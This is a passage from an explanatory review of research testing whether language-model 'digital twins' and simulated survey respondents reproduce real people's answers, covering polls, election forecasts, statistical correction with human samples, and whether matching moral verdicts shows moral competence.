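The games showed no such improvement. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of $5 to share with a stranger. With choices rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for demographic simulations and 0.29 for twins with both kinds of data. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the game. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' tendency to choose whatever earns the most money. They also suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves but not how they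 act when money is at stake.

Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. The team designed the study and collected its data before the company was founded but revised the paper afterwards, so independent tests are particularly valuable.

### Nineteen new studies with the Twin-2K-500 participants

In an early test, the Twin-2K-500 twins scored 72% on the held-out questions, or 88% after normalisation. This accuracy measure differs from Park and colleagues' because it gives credit for near misses:

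$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|x-y|}{\text{range}}$$

Here $x$ is the person's answer, $y$ is the twin's, and the range is the distance between the ends of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, pointed out that this test had no comparison with simpler personas and relied on famous experiments, whose results may have been in the model's training data. The team, which included Toubia, therefore invited the same participants to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers preregistered the studies and the main performance measures. GPT-4.1 answered as each participant, with the person's answers to the original questions in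 its prompt (about 128,000 characters).

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the person had answered | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins and the demographic personas did not differ significantly in accuracy. The full twins had a higher correlation, so they were better at predicting which people give higher answers than others. In Peng and colleagues' example, two people rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, and the twins 3 and 5. Both predictions are off by one point for each person, but the twins put the two people in the right order.

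A correlation of 0.197 is low. The twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question. Peng and colleagues calculate that even when estimating the average answer of all participants, using the twins is about as accurate as asking ten people.

Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations in 2024, partly because they computed them across questions for each person. That method also gives a model credit for predicting which statements most people agree with more. Peng and colleagues instead computed the correlation across people for each question, which is closer to what a researcher needs to predict who will vote for a candidate or buy a product.

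Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the participants' data. The highest correlation was only 0.232, from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues compare twins to funhouse mirrors because the errors follow patterns. They identified five.

| Distortion | Meaning | Example |
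|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Twins are too much like each other and the plain model | Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Twins rely too much on demographic traits | Twins' answers were closer to those of demographic personas than to those of the real people |
| Representation bias | Twins are more accurate for some groups | Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income |
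| Ideological bias | Twins' errors lean towards particular views | Twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than people were |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins know too much and reason too well | Twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers |

The first distortion, stereotyping, is the same flattening that earlier researchers found in simulated groups. It persisted even though each prompt contained hundreds of answers from the person being imitated. The news release on Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of as the particular woman it imitates.

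The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it first appears. On answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the full twins were 0.132 away from the demographic personas and 0.252 away from the real people. But in the original dataset, people's repeated answers were about 0.18 away from their first ones, so even an excellent twin would differ noticeably from its person. The twins and personas come from the same model, so they share its habits and lack this human inconsistency, which brings their answers closer together whether or not the model relies on stereotypes. Better evidence is that the twins were no more accurate than the demographic personas.

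The twins were more likely than people to believe that others are fair and can be trusted, and they thought online targeting intruded less on their privacy. Their ideological bias therefore does not fit neatly on a left-right scale. A company that used twins to test public reaction to a new tracking tool could overestimate how favourable it would be.

Training-data leakage complicated the results on rationality. The twins were tested for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected for them. They showed no default effect in a newly designed experiment but a strong one in a classic version, probably because the model's training text described the classic result. Tests based on well-known experiments can therefore make twins look more human than they are.

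Park and colleagues ran some of the same checks in 2026 and got better results. Their demographic simulations gave the same answer as a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time, but matched the real person only 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers matched the simulation with no personal information 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. They were also slightly closer to the person than to a demographic simulation, which suggests that enough relevant information can overcome stereotyping.

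The two teams used different models, but the bigger difference is probably how closely the information in the prompt related to the questions. The survey answers that Park and colleagues put in the prompt came from the same questionnaire as the answers they predicted, while Peng and colleagues asked new questions on subjects from luxury goods to privacy.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) fits this explanation. The study built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey covering work, family, health and household matters, among other topics. It held out 183 questions and gave open models up to each person's entire remaining record. The highest accuracy was 78.8%, and the highest correlation across people was 0.59, three times the figure in the funhouse study. A person's income, job and family situation are closely linked, so their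 other answers in the survey probably help a lot in predicting the held-out ones.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that more information about a person helped, but with diminishing returns. They ranked questions by how much people's answers varied, and most of the benefit came from the three quarters with the most variation. Giving the model the raw questions and answers worked better than giving it a written summary of the person. Having the model reason before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy.

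### Unseen questions in a Taiwanese election survey

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested whether a model can predict a person's views on some political questions from their views on others. They used a survey of 1,206 people taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. The prompt for each person contained five demographic variables, their answers to 28 questions, and information on how the whole population had answered. Three open models, which had not been trained on the survey, then predicted each person's answers to 14 other questions.

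| Method | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Random forest, using traits and the 28 answers | 58.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 52.1% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 51.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 47.6% |
| Logistic regression, using traits only | 47.0% |
| Most common answer | 46.6% |

The random forest, a statistical method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned from about 960 respondents to the same survey, while the language models had no such examples. Ku and colleagues emphasise that Qwen came within about six percentage points of the random forest, reaching roughly 90% of its accuracy. But compared with always guessing the most common answer, using the person's answers gained Qwen 5.5 points and the random forest 11.7, so Qwen's gain was slightly less than half as large.

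The test was also easier than "unseen" suggests. For each question the model had to predict, the researchers made sure the prompt contained at least one of the person's answers on a related topic. For example, if the question was about trust in the executive branch, the prompt included the person's answers about trust in other institutions. The model still had to infer how one attitude relates to another rather than copy an answer.

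Accuracy differed greatly by topic. Averaged over the models, it was 67% for which party would best improve welfare, where knowing someone's party helps a lot. It was 44% for the economic outlook and 23% for whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. The last question has an 11-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, but the random forest still got 56% right. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on a sensitive subject. The models may instead have exaggerated the disagreement. Two of the three models gave more widely spread answers than real people did, while the random forest's answers were less spread out, which suggests that many people chose the same point on the scale.

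The random forest's answers also varied too little on average, with 72% of the human standard deviation, compared with 84% for Qwen. The twins' lack of variety therefore comes partly from the conflict between predicting individuals and reproducing a population's spread, and partly from the language models.

### Whether whole sets of answers resemble real people's

A simulated population can match the share of real people who give each answer to every question, yet combine those answers in ways no real person does. Suppose half of a town supports both a new road and a new bridge, and the other half opposes both. A simulation that decides each answer by coin toss will get the support for each project about right, but about half of its simulated residents will support one project and oppose the other, which nobody in the town does.

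Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this kind of error. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and calculated the distance between any two people by averaging the differences between their answers. Their score, the respondent coverage gap, is

$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}$$

The score is the 95th percentile of real people's distances to the nearest simulated person, divided by the 95th percentile of their distances to the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be, and higher scores mean some real people have no close match.

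The test used American respondents to the World Values Survey and the ANES voter survey. Six models each simulated 100 people for many groups defined by up to eight traits. For each simulated person, the models answered one question at a time and could see up to three of that person's earlier answers.

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
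| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Best language model | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| Worst language model | 1.28 | 1.37 |

The third row is the coin-toss method from the town, using the real percentages for each question. The copula is a statistical method that also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers goes together. Both use the answers of the group they simulate, so they are reference points more than fair competitors. But when Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers to match the real percentages on every question, the models did better than the coin-toss method and still worse than the copula, so correcting each question separately fixes only part of the problem.

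Simulating 10,000 people per group instead of 100 brought the coin-toss method to 1.00 on the World Values Survey, but the three models tested stayed between 1.09 and 1.13. More capable models, longer reasoning and a full record of earlier answers generally reduced the gap. A few set-ups did slightly better than the coin-toss method, but none matched the copula.

Llama 3.3's simulated people stayed close to typical sets of answers, so real people with unusual combinations of opinions had no simulated counterpart. Qwen 3.5 failed differently on ANES, where many of its simulated people gave combinations of answers unusually far from any real person's.

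Kumagae and Kaneko tested personas built from demographic traits, but a population of digital twins might do better. In Park and colleagues' study, rich data brought the average correlation between pairs of answers much closer to the average for humans, though it was still nearly twice as high.

### Predicting one person's moral views

None of these studies focused on moral verdicts, so they give only indirect evidence about how well a twin would predict them. On acts that nearly everyone condemns, a twin is hardly necessary, because the common verdict is right for almost everybody. Personal information matters most where people are divided, and there the correlation across people is the figure to look at. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and so do their twins, the share of twins that match their person is

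$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. With the 0.197 from the funhouse study, a twin would give its person's verdict about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With the German panel's 0.59, it would be right about 80% of the time. Which figure is nearer the truth for a given moral question probably depends on whether the prompt contains the person's views on something closely related.

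Peng and colleagues found higher correlations on outcomes related to helping others, conflict and personality. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than the others, and the twins seemed to favour the acceptable answer. Many moral questions have an answer that people feel they ought to give, so a twin may be least reliable for people who are willing to give a different one.

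One of the Taiwanese questions is close to a moral one. It asked whether it would be good to have a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament or elections. The models predicted people's answers correctly 47% of the time on average, and the random forest 51%. Ku and colleagues suggest that this question calls for moral judgment and depends only weakly on party. The models' answers also had less than half the spread of people's answers. When a moral issue does divide the parties, a twin can predict well from the person's party, but so can a much simpler persona.

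A twin's prediction of a moral view may also just repeat what the person said in the interview. If someone spent ten minutes explaining their opposition to the death penalty, their twin will oppose it too. To test whether the model can work out that person's verdict on an unfamiliar case, researchers would have to withhold everything the person said about related cases, as well as the question itself. They would also need to check the twins of people whose views don't follow the usual pattern, such as someone who opposes both abortion and gun control but wants much higher welfare spending. Kumagae and Kaneko's results suggest that models often fail to produce such people, and stereotypes would cause the largest errors in their twins.

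## Tests by polling organisations and correction with human answers (2025–2026)

Pollsters have good reason to hope that simulated respondents work, because only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a report from the survey company Verasight. Gallup began studying simulated respondents in 2026, and other firms already sell them.

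In 2025 and 2026, the Pew Research Center and Verasight compared silicon samples and digital twins with their own surveys. Pew is a non-profit whose polls supplied the human answers for many of the academic tests. Verasight sells access to a panel of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in simulated respondents failing, but its reports describe their methods in detail and include the cases where the simulations did well.

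### Pew's digital twins

The Pew Research Center uses simulated respondents to learn about the method, not to report public opinion. In a 2026 interview published by Pew, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, said that simulated respondents stereotype groups, do worse on Republicans' views and understate disagreement.

Pew published its full test on 30 September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and five co-authors, 2026) concluded that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

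Both errors can arise when each twin gives the most likely answer for someone like it. If 60% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, support among the twins becomes 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, so a gap of 15 points grows to 100. The model can misrepresent both groups in this way even if it has learned the majority view of each correctly.

The result for Republicans agrees with what Shor and colleagues found for GPT-3.5.

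### Verasight's tests, from Trump to velociraptors

In its first test, in 2025, Verasight wrote a persona for each of 1,500 real respondents from their demographic traits and party, and tried five OpenAI models. GPT-4o mini did best, and the newer o3 and GPT-5 later did worse. The model's estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was about four points off, but its errors averaged about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents, and it predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of him. On a less familiar question, about relaxing zoning rules to build more homes, it put the wrong side ahead and gave almost no "don't know" answers.

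In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Verasight tried to improve its predictions by switching to GPT-5, having it reason step by step, and telling it each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Predictions of the vote for Congress improved, but those of Trump's approval got worse, and the estimate for immigration was still 11.3 points off.

Next, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit their own questions. It put the questions to 2,000 Americans and to GPT-5.2, which answered in the role of each respondent. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports an average error of 14.5 percentage points per answer option over 52 single-answer questions. The error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

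The model came within 2.5 points on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests, and within 3.8 on interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park. It was 30 points off on people's experiences of inadequate medical care and 33 off on whether employers respect online degrees. Each persona included the person's 2024 vote, which is very useful for predicting their view of Trump but of little use for predicting their experiences of medical care.

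Even the figure of 14.5 makes the model look more accurate than it was, because Morris and Leff left out the questions that let people tick several answers. One of these asked which animals the respondent could defeat unarmed. Across all such questions, the model never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had ticked.

### Giving the method its best chance

In June 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could. They called it THESEUS, and it works as follows:

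1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from the Census Bureau's anonymised records, with their real age, race, education, income and location.
2. Use statistical models, fitted to about 15,000 of Verasight's own interviews, to give each of them a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their finances and a level of news consumption.
3. Have GPT-5.4 state the probability that such a person would give each answer to 16 questions.
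4. Weight the results to match the population, as a pollster would.

The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied a lot between questions.

| Question | Average error per answer option, points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress people support | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third party | 10.1 |
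| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

A real poll of 1,000 people will typically be about 1.3 points off by chance alone on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, so the first two results are nearly as good as a new poll. But Morris and colleagues note that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in answers to those two questions, and THESEUS took all three from human interviews. Much of its accuracy there therefore came from the people Verasight had already surveyed. The Venezuela question was hard because the American operation there took place after the model's training ended.

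Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the remaining error came from the method rather than the sample size. Having the model reason about each person step by step helped more, cutting the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, although Ahnert and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from reasoning.

The errors within party groups were much larger, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. They also went in the opposite direction from the ones Pew found. THESEUS made Democrats and Republicans too moderate, moving each group towards an even split.

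The design of THESEUS may explain this compression. It uses separate models to predict party, ideology and past vote from a person's demographics and location. If it also draws these traits separately, some of its Democrats will be very conservative Trump voters, a very rare combination, and the language model will give them mixed opinions. The compression did not affect Black voters, young people or college graduates, whose defining traits came directly from the census. Asking for probabilities may also have contributed, since it lets a model spread probability across several answers instead of choosing one.

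### Fourteen Senate races

Elections allow a cleaner test, because a prediction made before the vote cannot draw on the result. They are also easier to simulate, since party predicts votes so well. Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) listed synthetic AI surveys and fake respondents among the reasons for the difficulty.

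Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed population table, adjusted to match the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

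| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin, points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans, points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between the two main candidates, so an error of 8.3 points in the margin is an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more. Its square is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around that average. Without the lean, the simulation would still have been off by about 6 points and the polls by about 5. The simulation therefore did worse than the polls partly because it favoured Republicans more and partly because it was worse at predicting how the states differed.

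Both methods erred in the same direction, which suggests that some of the error had a common cause, such as a late change in opinion or an unexpected mix of voters. Simulated voters did somewhat worse than polls in these races, but preliminary counts from only 14 races in one year can't show how much worse they would usually do.

The researchers also compared the simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll, a large survey of real voters. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the differences too small. Its largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 had also been least accurate for independents in the elections of 2012 to 2020.

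### Why a small human sample helps

Researchers cannot find such errors by rerunning a simulation. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks. They collected three human samples and generated 21 simulated ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulations could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing the human results.

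Finding the error takes some real answers to the same question. Rectification uses a small set of them to measure how far off the model is, and then subtracts that amount from the model's estimate for a much larger simulated sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j)$$

The first term is the average of the model's answers $\hat y_i$ for $N$ simulated people. The second is the average difference between the answers $y_j$ of $n$ real people and the answers the model gives when simulating those same people.

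Suppose a model answers for 10,000 simulated people and 62% of its answers are yes. The researcher also surveys 200 real people, of whom 55% say yes, and has the model answer in the role of each of them. The model answers yes for 64% of them, which is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

The same calculation can start from the 55%. The model's answers for the 200 real people are 2 points more favourable than its answers for the whole population, so the 200 are probably a little keener than average. Rectification therefore lowers their 55% by 2 points, to 53%. The model provides an estimate of how the small sample happens to differ from everyone else.

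That estimate is useful only if the model can tell, to some degree, who will say yes. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-\hat y)}{n}$$

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, then $\operatorname{Var}(y-\hat y)$ is the share of people whose answer the model gets wrong, minus the square of the average error. With 17% wrong and an average error of 0.09, this is 0.17 − 0.09² ≈ 0.162. Dividing by 200, adding the small first term and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.9 points. Using only the 200 people's answers would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

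If the model and the person disagree 30% of the time, the standard error rises to 3.9 points, and the researcher would do better to ignore the model. With these numbers, using the model helps only if they disagree less than about 25% of the time.

### Weighting the model's answers

To avoid that loss, researchers multiply the model's answers by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The estimate becomes

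$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar{\hat y}_N-\bar{\hat y}_n)$$

where $\bar y_n$ is the average answer of the real people, $\bar{\hat y}_n$ the model's average for those people, and $\bar{\hat y}_N$ its average for the large sample. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human answers. The weight that makes the variance smallest is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,\hat y)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}$$

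so the less the model's answers vary with people's, the less they count.

| Model and person disagree | Best weight | Standard error, best weight | Standard error, weight of 1 | Standard error, people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.67 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

With the best weight, adding even the poorer model's answers gives a slightly better estimate than the human answers alone. In practice, researchers have to estimate the weight from the same small sample, which reduces precision somewhat, so a model whose answers are almost unrelated to people's can make the estimate slightly worse.

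When the simulated sample is much larger than the human one, $n$ real people with rectification are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

people without it, where $r$ is the correlation between the model's answers and people's. This is the same correlation across people that researchers report for digital twins. With the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues measured, 1,000 respondents would be worth roughly 1,040. With the 0.59 from the German panel, they would be worth about 1,530.

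Whether the first gain is worthwhile depends on the price. Verasight says 15,000 interviews on its panel cost $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4.50 each, so another 40 would cost about $180. Ten thousand short simulated interviews would cost about $50 at the prices Lam and colleagues paid, but the very long prompts for Peng and colleagues' twins would cost much more.

The last formula does not include the size of the model's average error, so a model that overstates support by 30 points can be as useful as an accurate one if its answers are just as closely related to people's. However, a model that flattens answers completely adds nothing to a survey on the moral questions where people agree most. If every respondent it simulates gives the same answer, as GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans did about theft and bribery, the model's average is the same for the small and large samples, the difference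 in brackets is zero, and the corrected estimate is just the human average.

Rectification also requires the real people to be a random sample of the population that the simulated people represent, and the researcher has to prompt the model in the same way for both. If trusting people are more likely to answer surveys, the corrected estimate will overstate trust, however many people the model simulates.

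### What 100 real answers can correct

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested rectification on three questions from American surveys. One, from a national nutrition survey, asked what people had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the researchers used the answers to estimate average calorie intake. The other two, from Pew's panel, asked whether people live better than their parents did at the same age and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions.

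The researchers used GPT-4o mini and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and produced the simulated answers in four ways. Two used only prompts, which contained either a person's traits or a persona that another model had written from that person's earlier answers. For the other two, the researchers trained the models further (fine-tuning) on either earlier answers from the same survey or a separate collection of 3,229 Pew questions. They then corrected each set of simulated answers using the answers of 100 real people.

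The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the true figure. The last column shows, for the calorie question only, how many more people a survey without a model would need for the same precision.

| Source of the simulated answers | No correction | Corrected, weight of 1 | Corrected, best weight | Gain in effective sample, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
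| Fine-tuning on other Pew questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Prompt with traits | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Prompt with a persona | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 14.2% |

Without correction, all four simulation methods had larger average errors than a baseline with no language model. The baseline, which reused people's previous day of eating and picked answers to the Pew questions at random, was off by 24.1% on average.

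Correction with a weight of 1 brought the estimates much closer but made them less precise than the human answers alone. Depending on the method, the corrected estimates using the 100 people were only as precise as the answers of 57 to 68 people without correction. With the best weight, every method gained precision, by up to 14.2%.

The models contributed less to the large drop in error than it might seem, because most of each corrected estimate came from the 100 real people. The best weights on the models' answers averaged about 0.15 for the calorie question, 0.3 for the one about parents and 0.05 for the one about the Supreme Court. Answers to the Supreme Court question run from 1 to 4 and average 3.57, so their standard deviation cannot exceed about 1.05, and the standard error for 100 people alone is at most 2.9% of the average. The corrected estimates for that question were off by 3.1%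 to 7.7%, which is no better than the 100 people would be expected to do without the models.

Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 real answers between fine-tuning a model and correcting it. The same answers cannot be used for both, because a model will look more accurate than it is on answers it learned from. On the calorie question, the error was smallest when 200 answers went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. Using more for fine-tuning made the estimates slightly more precise but further from the truth. They therefore advise against the common practice of using all the human answers for fine-tuning, but caution that the best split will vary between surveys.

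Applying a single correction to everybody can also make the estimates for some groups worse. On the calorie question, correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. It reduced the error for the other five groups tested, which were defined by race or income. A single shift cannot fix errors that differ between groups, which is the kind Pew and Verasight found. The alternative is to correct each group with real respondents from that group, but pollsters have the most trouble reaching people in groups as small as Black Republicans.

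Rectification also does not change individual answers. It can correct an estimate of how many people consider an act wrong, but it does not fix a digital twin's incorrect prediction of its own person's verdict.

### Simulated participants in experiments

Rectification can also apply to experiments, where the quantity of interest is the difference between two groups. Broska, Howes and van Loon proposed a "mixed-subjects design" in 2025, in which, as Krsteski and colleagues describe it, researchers treat a model's predictions as extra observations alongside the answers of human participants. In the weighted form, the estimate of the treatment effect is

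$$\hat\tau = \tau_n + \lambda\,(\hat\tau_N-\hat\tau_n)$$

Here $\tau_n$ is the effect among the human participants, $\hat\tau_n$ is the effect the model predicts for those same participants, and $\hat\tau_N$ is the effect it predicts for a large simulated sample. Suppose a message raises support for a carbon tax by 4 points among 400 participants, and the model predicts an effect of 7 points for them and 6 points for 10,000 simulated people. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 4 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 3.5 points.

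GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, but this matters little here because the error inflates both predictions and the method uses only the difference between them. The design also protects against the problem Li and Ji found, where realistic simulated answers gave the wrong treatment effects. If the model's predictions are unrelated to what participants do, the best weight for them is close to zero and the result is close to that of the human experiment.

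The gain in precision again depends on how well the model predicts individuals within each group. At a correlation of about 0.2, an experiment with 400 participants becomes as precise as one with about 417, which would rarely change whether it detects an effect. A model may be more useful earlier, for choosing which messages to test, because ranking messages does not require predicting each person's answer.

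## What matching people's verdicts shows about moral competence

A pollster who corrects a model's answers with human ones only needs to know what people think, but someone who asks a model for moral advice, or lets it choose which patient gets a kidney, needs it to judge well. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar calls this normative competence, the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He separates an analytical part, knowing which actions the reasons support, from a practical part, the disposition to take those actions. A person can have one part without the other. Someone may know they should report a friend for burglary and still keep quiet, and someone else may reliably make good choices without ever being able to explain them.

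Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence in an article by UAB Reporter (2026), the university's news site. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate. It is competent if it also produces them because of the considerations that matter morally. Most tests of language models measure how often a model's verdicts agree with people's, which is a weaker standard than either. Agreement would show competence only if the model reached its verdicts on the right grounds, the people it agreed with were right, and the model used the same knowledge when judging for itself.

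### The case for learning ethics from verdicts

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, offer the most developed argument that predicting people's verdicts shows something about moral competence. They trace their approach to the "decision procedure for ethics" that John Rawls proposed in 1951. As they describe it, a philosopher would present many moral situations to many people and look for patterns in their judgments that reveal the underlying values. Rawls never carried out the procedure. Cognitive scientists began running small laboratory versions about fifty years later, and the Delphi team sees its model as the same idea on a much larger scale.

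The team gives two reasons for starting from examples instead of principles. First, rules against lying and against hurting loved ones conflict when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, and a machine has no conclusive way to settle the conflict. Second, researchers who write the rules build their own values into the system. Starting from many other people's judgments leaves less room for this, although the team accepts that it could not avoid value choices altogether.

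Children hear that hitting is wrong long before they can explain why, and most come to condemn violence themselves. People do not dismiss children's later judgments because they were learned this way, so learning from other people's verdicts cannot by itself disqualify a model's judgments. Predicting verdicts on unfamiliar acts also takes more than memory. A model that does it well must have picked up on features such as harm and intention, which often bear on whether an act is wrong. Good prediction is therefore some evidence of one part of analytical competence, noticing what matters.

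Rawls's procedure supports less than this, because in 1951 he asked only for the considered judgments of competent judges, meaning reasonable, well-informed people who had examined a case carefully and had nothing to gain from the outcome. A crowdworker who rates a phrase for pay may not meet that standard, and Jiang and colleagues mention critics who doubted the judges in earlier studies. Rawls later concluded that judgments alone were not enough. In reflective equilibrium, the method he described in 1971, people revise principles to fit judgments but also reject judgments, even popular ones, that conflict with the requirements of justice. A system that only predicts judgments has no basis for rejecting any of them, and the rules in Delphi-Hybrid were a first attempt to supply that basis.

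The comparison with children has a similar limit, because young people also form moral views that challenge those of their elders, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*. Training a model on the elders' verdicts rewards it for predicting them, even if the young are right to reject them.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Two people can agree that a colleague behaved well but disagree about the colleague's motives. Xiaoyan Wu and Jean-Claude Dreher tested whether people and models differ in this way in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. Their participants read about Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician who bills an insurer for services that nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either says nothing or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or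 a national newspaper.

Participants rated Bauer's character on 16 traits and Bauer's likely motives on 12 items, all on a scale from 1 to 6. The human ratings came from two existing samples of 125 and 742 people. Five models answered in the role of German respondents with a given age, gender and student status. They did this 200 times for each version of the story and each sample. The table uses the smaller human sample and shows how much the ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

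| Rating of Dr Bauer | Change among people | Change among the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated a whistleblower as having a better character and a stronger sense of duty than someone who stays silent. But people rated the whistleblower as no keener to help others and somewhat more hostile, while every model rated the whistleblower as keener to help. People who saw more hostility in the person they were judging also thought less of that person's character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. Rescaling the models' ratings to match the human averages would leave most of these differences in place.

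A researcher who looked only at character ratings would have missed all of this, because the models' averages correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. Those correlations are based on only four averages, one for each version of the story. Llama 3.1, the smallest of the five models, reached 0.92 even though it rated Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) and for going to the newspaper (4.08).

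The study covers a single story, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analyses. Many of the models' ratings were also at the top of the scale, which can make the link between two ratings look weaker than it is. More importantly, a model that differs from people is not necessarily wrong. Bauer is fictional, so we can't check what Bauer's motives really were, and the models' kinder interpretation may be the fairer one. The results show that models can't be assumed to share people's reasons just because they reach the same verdict, but they don't show that the models' reasons are worse.

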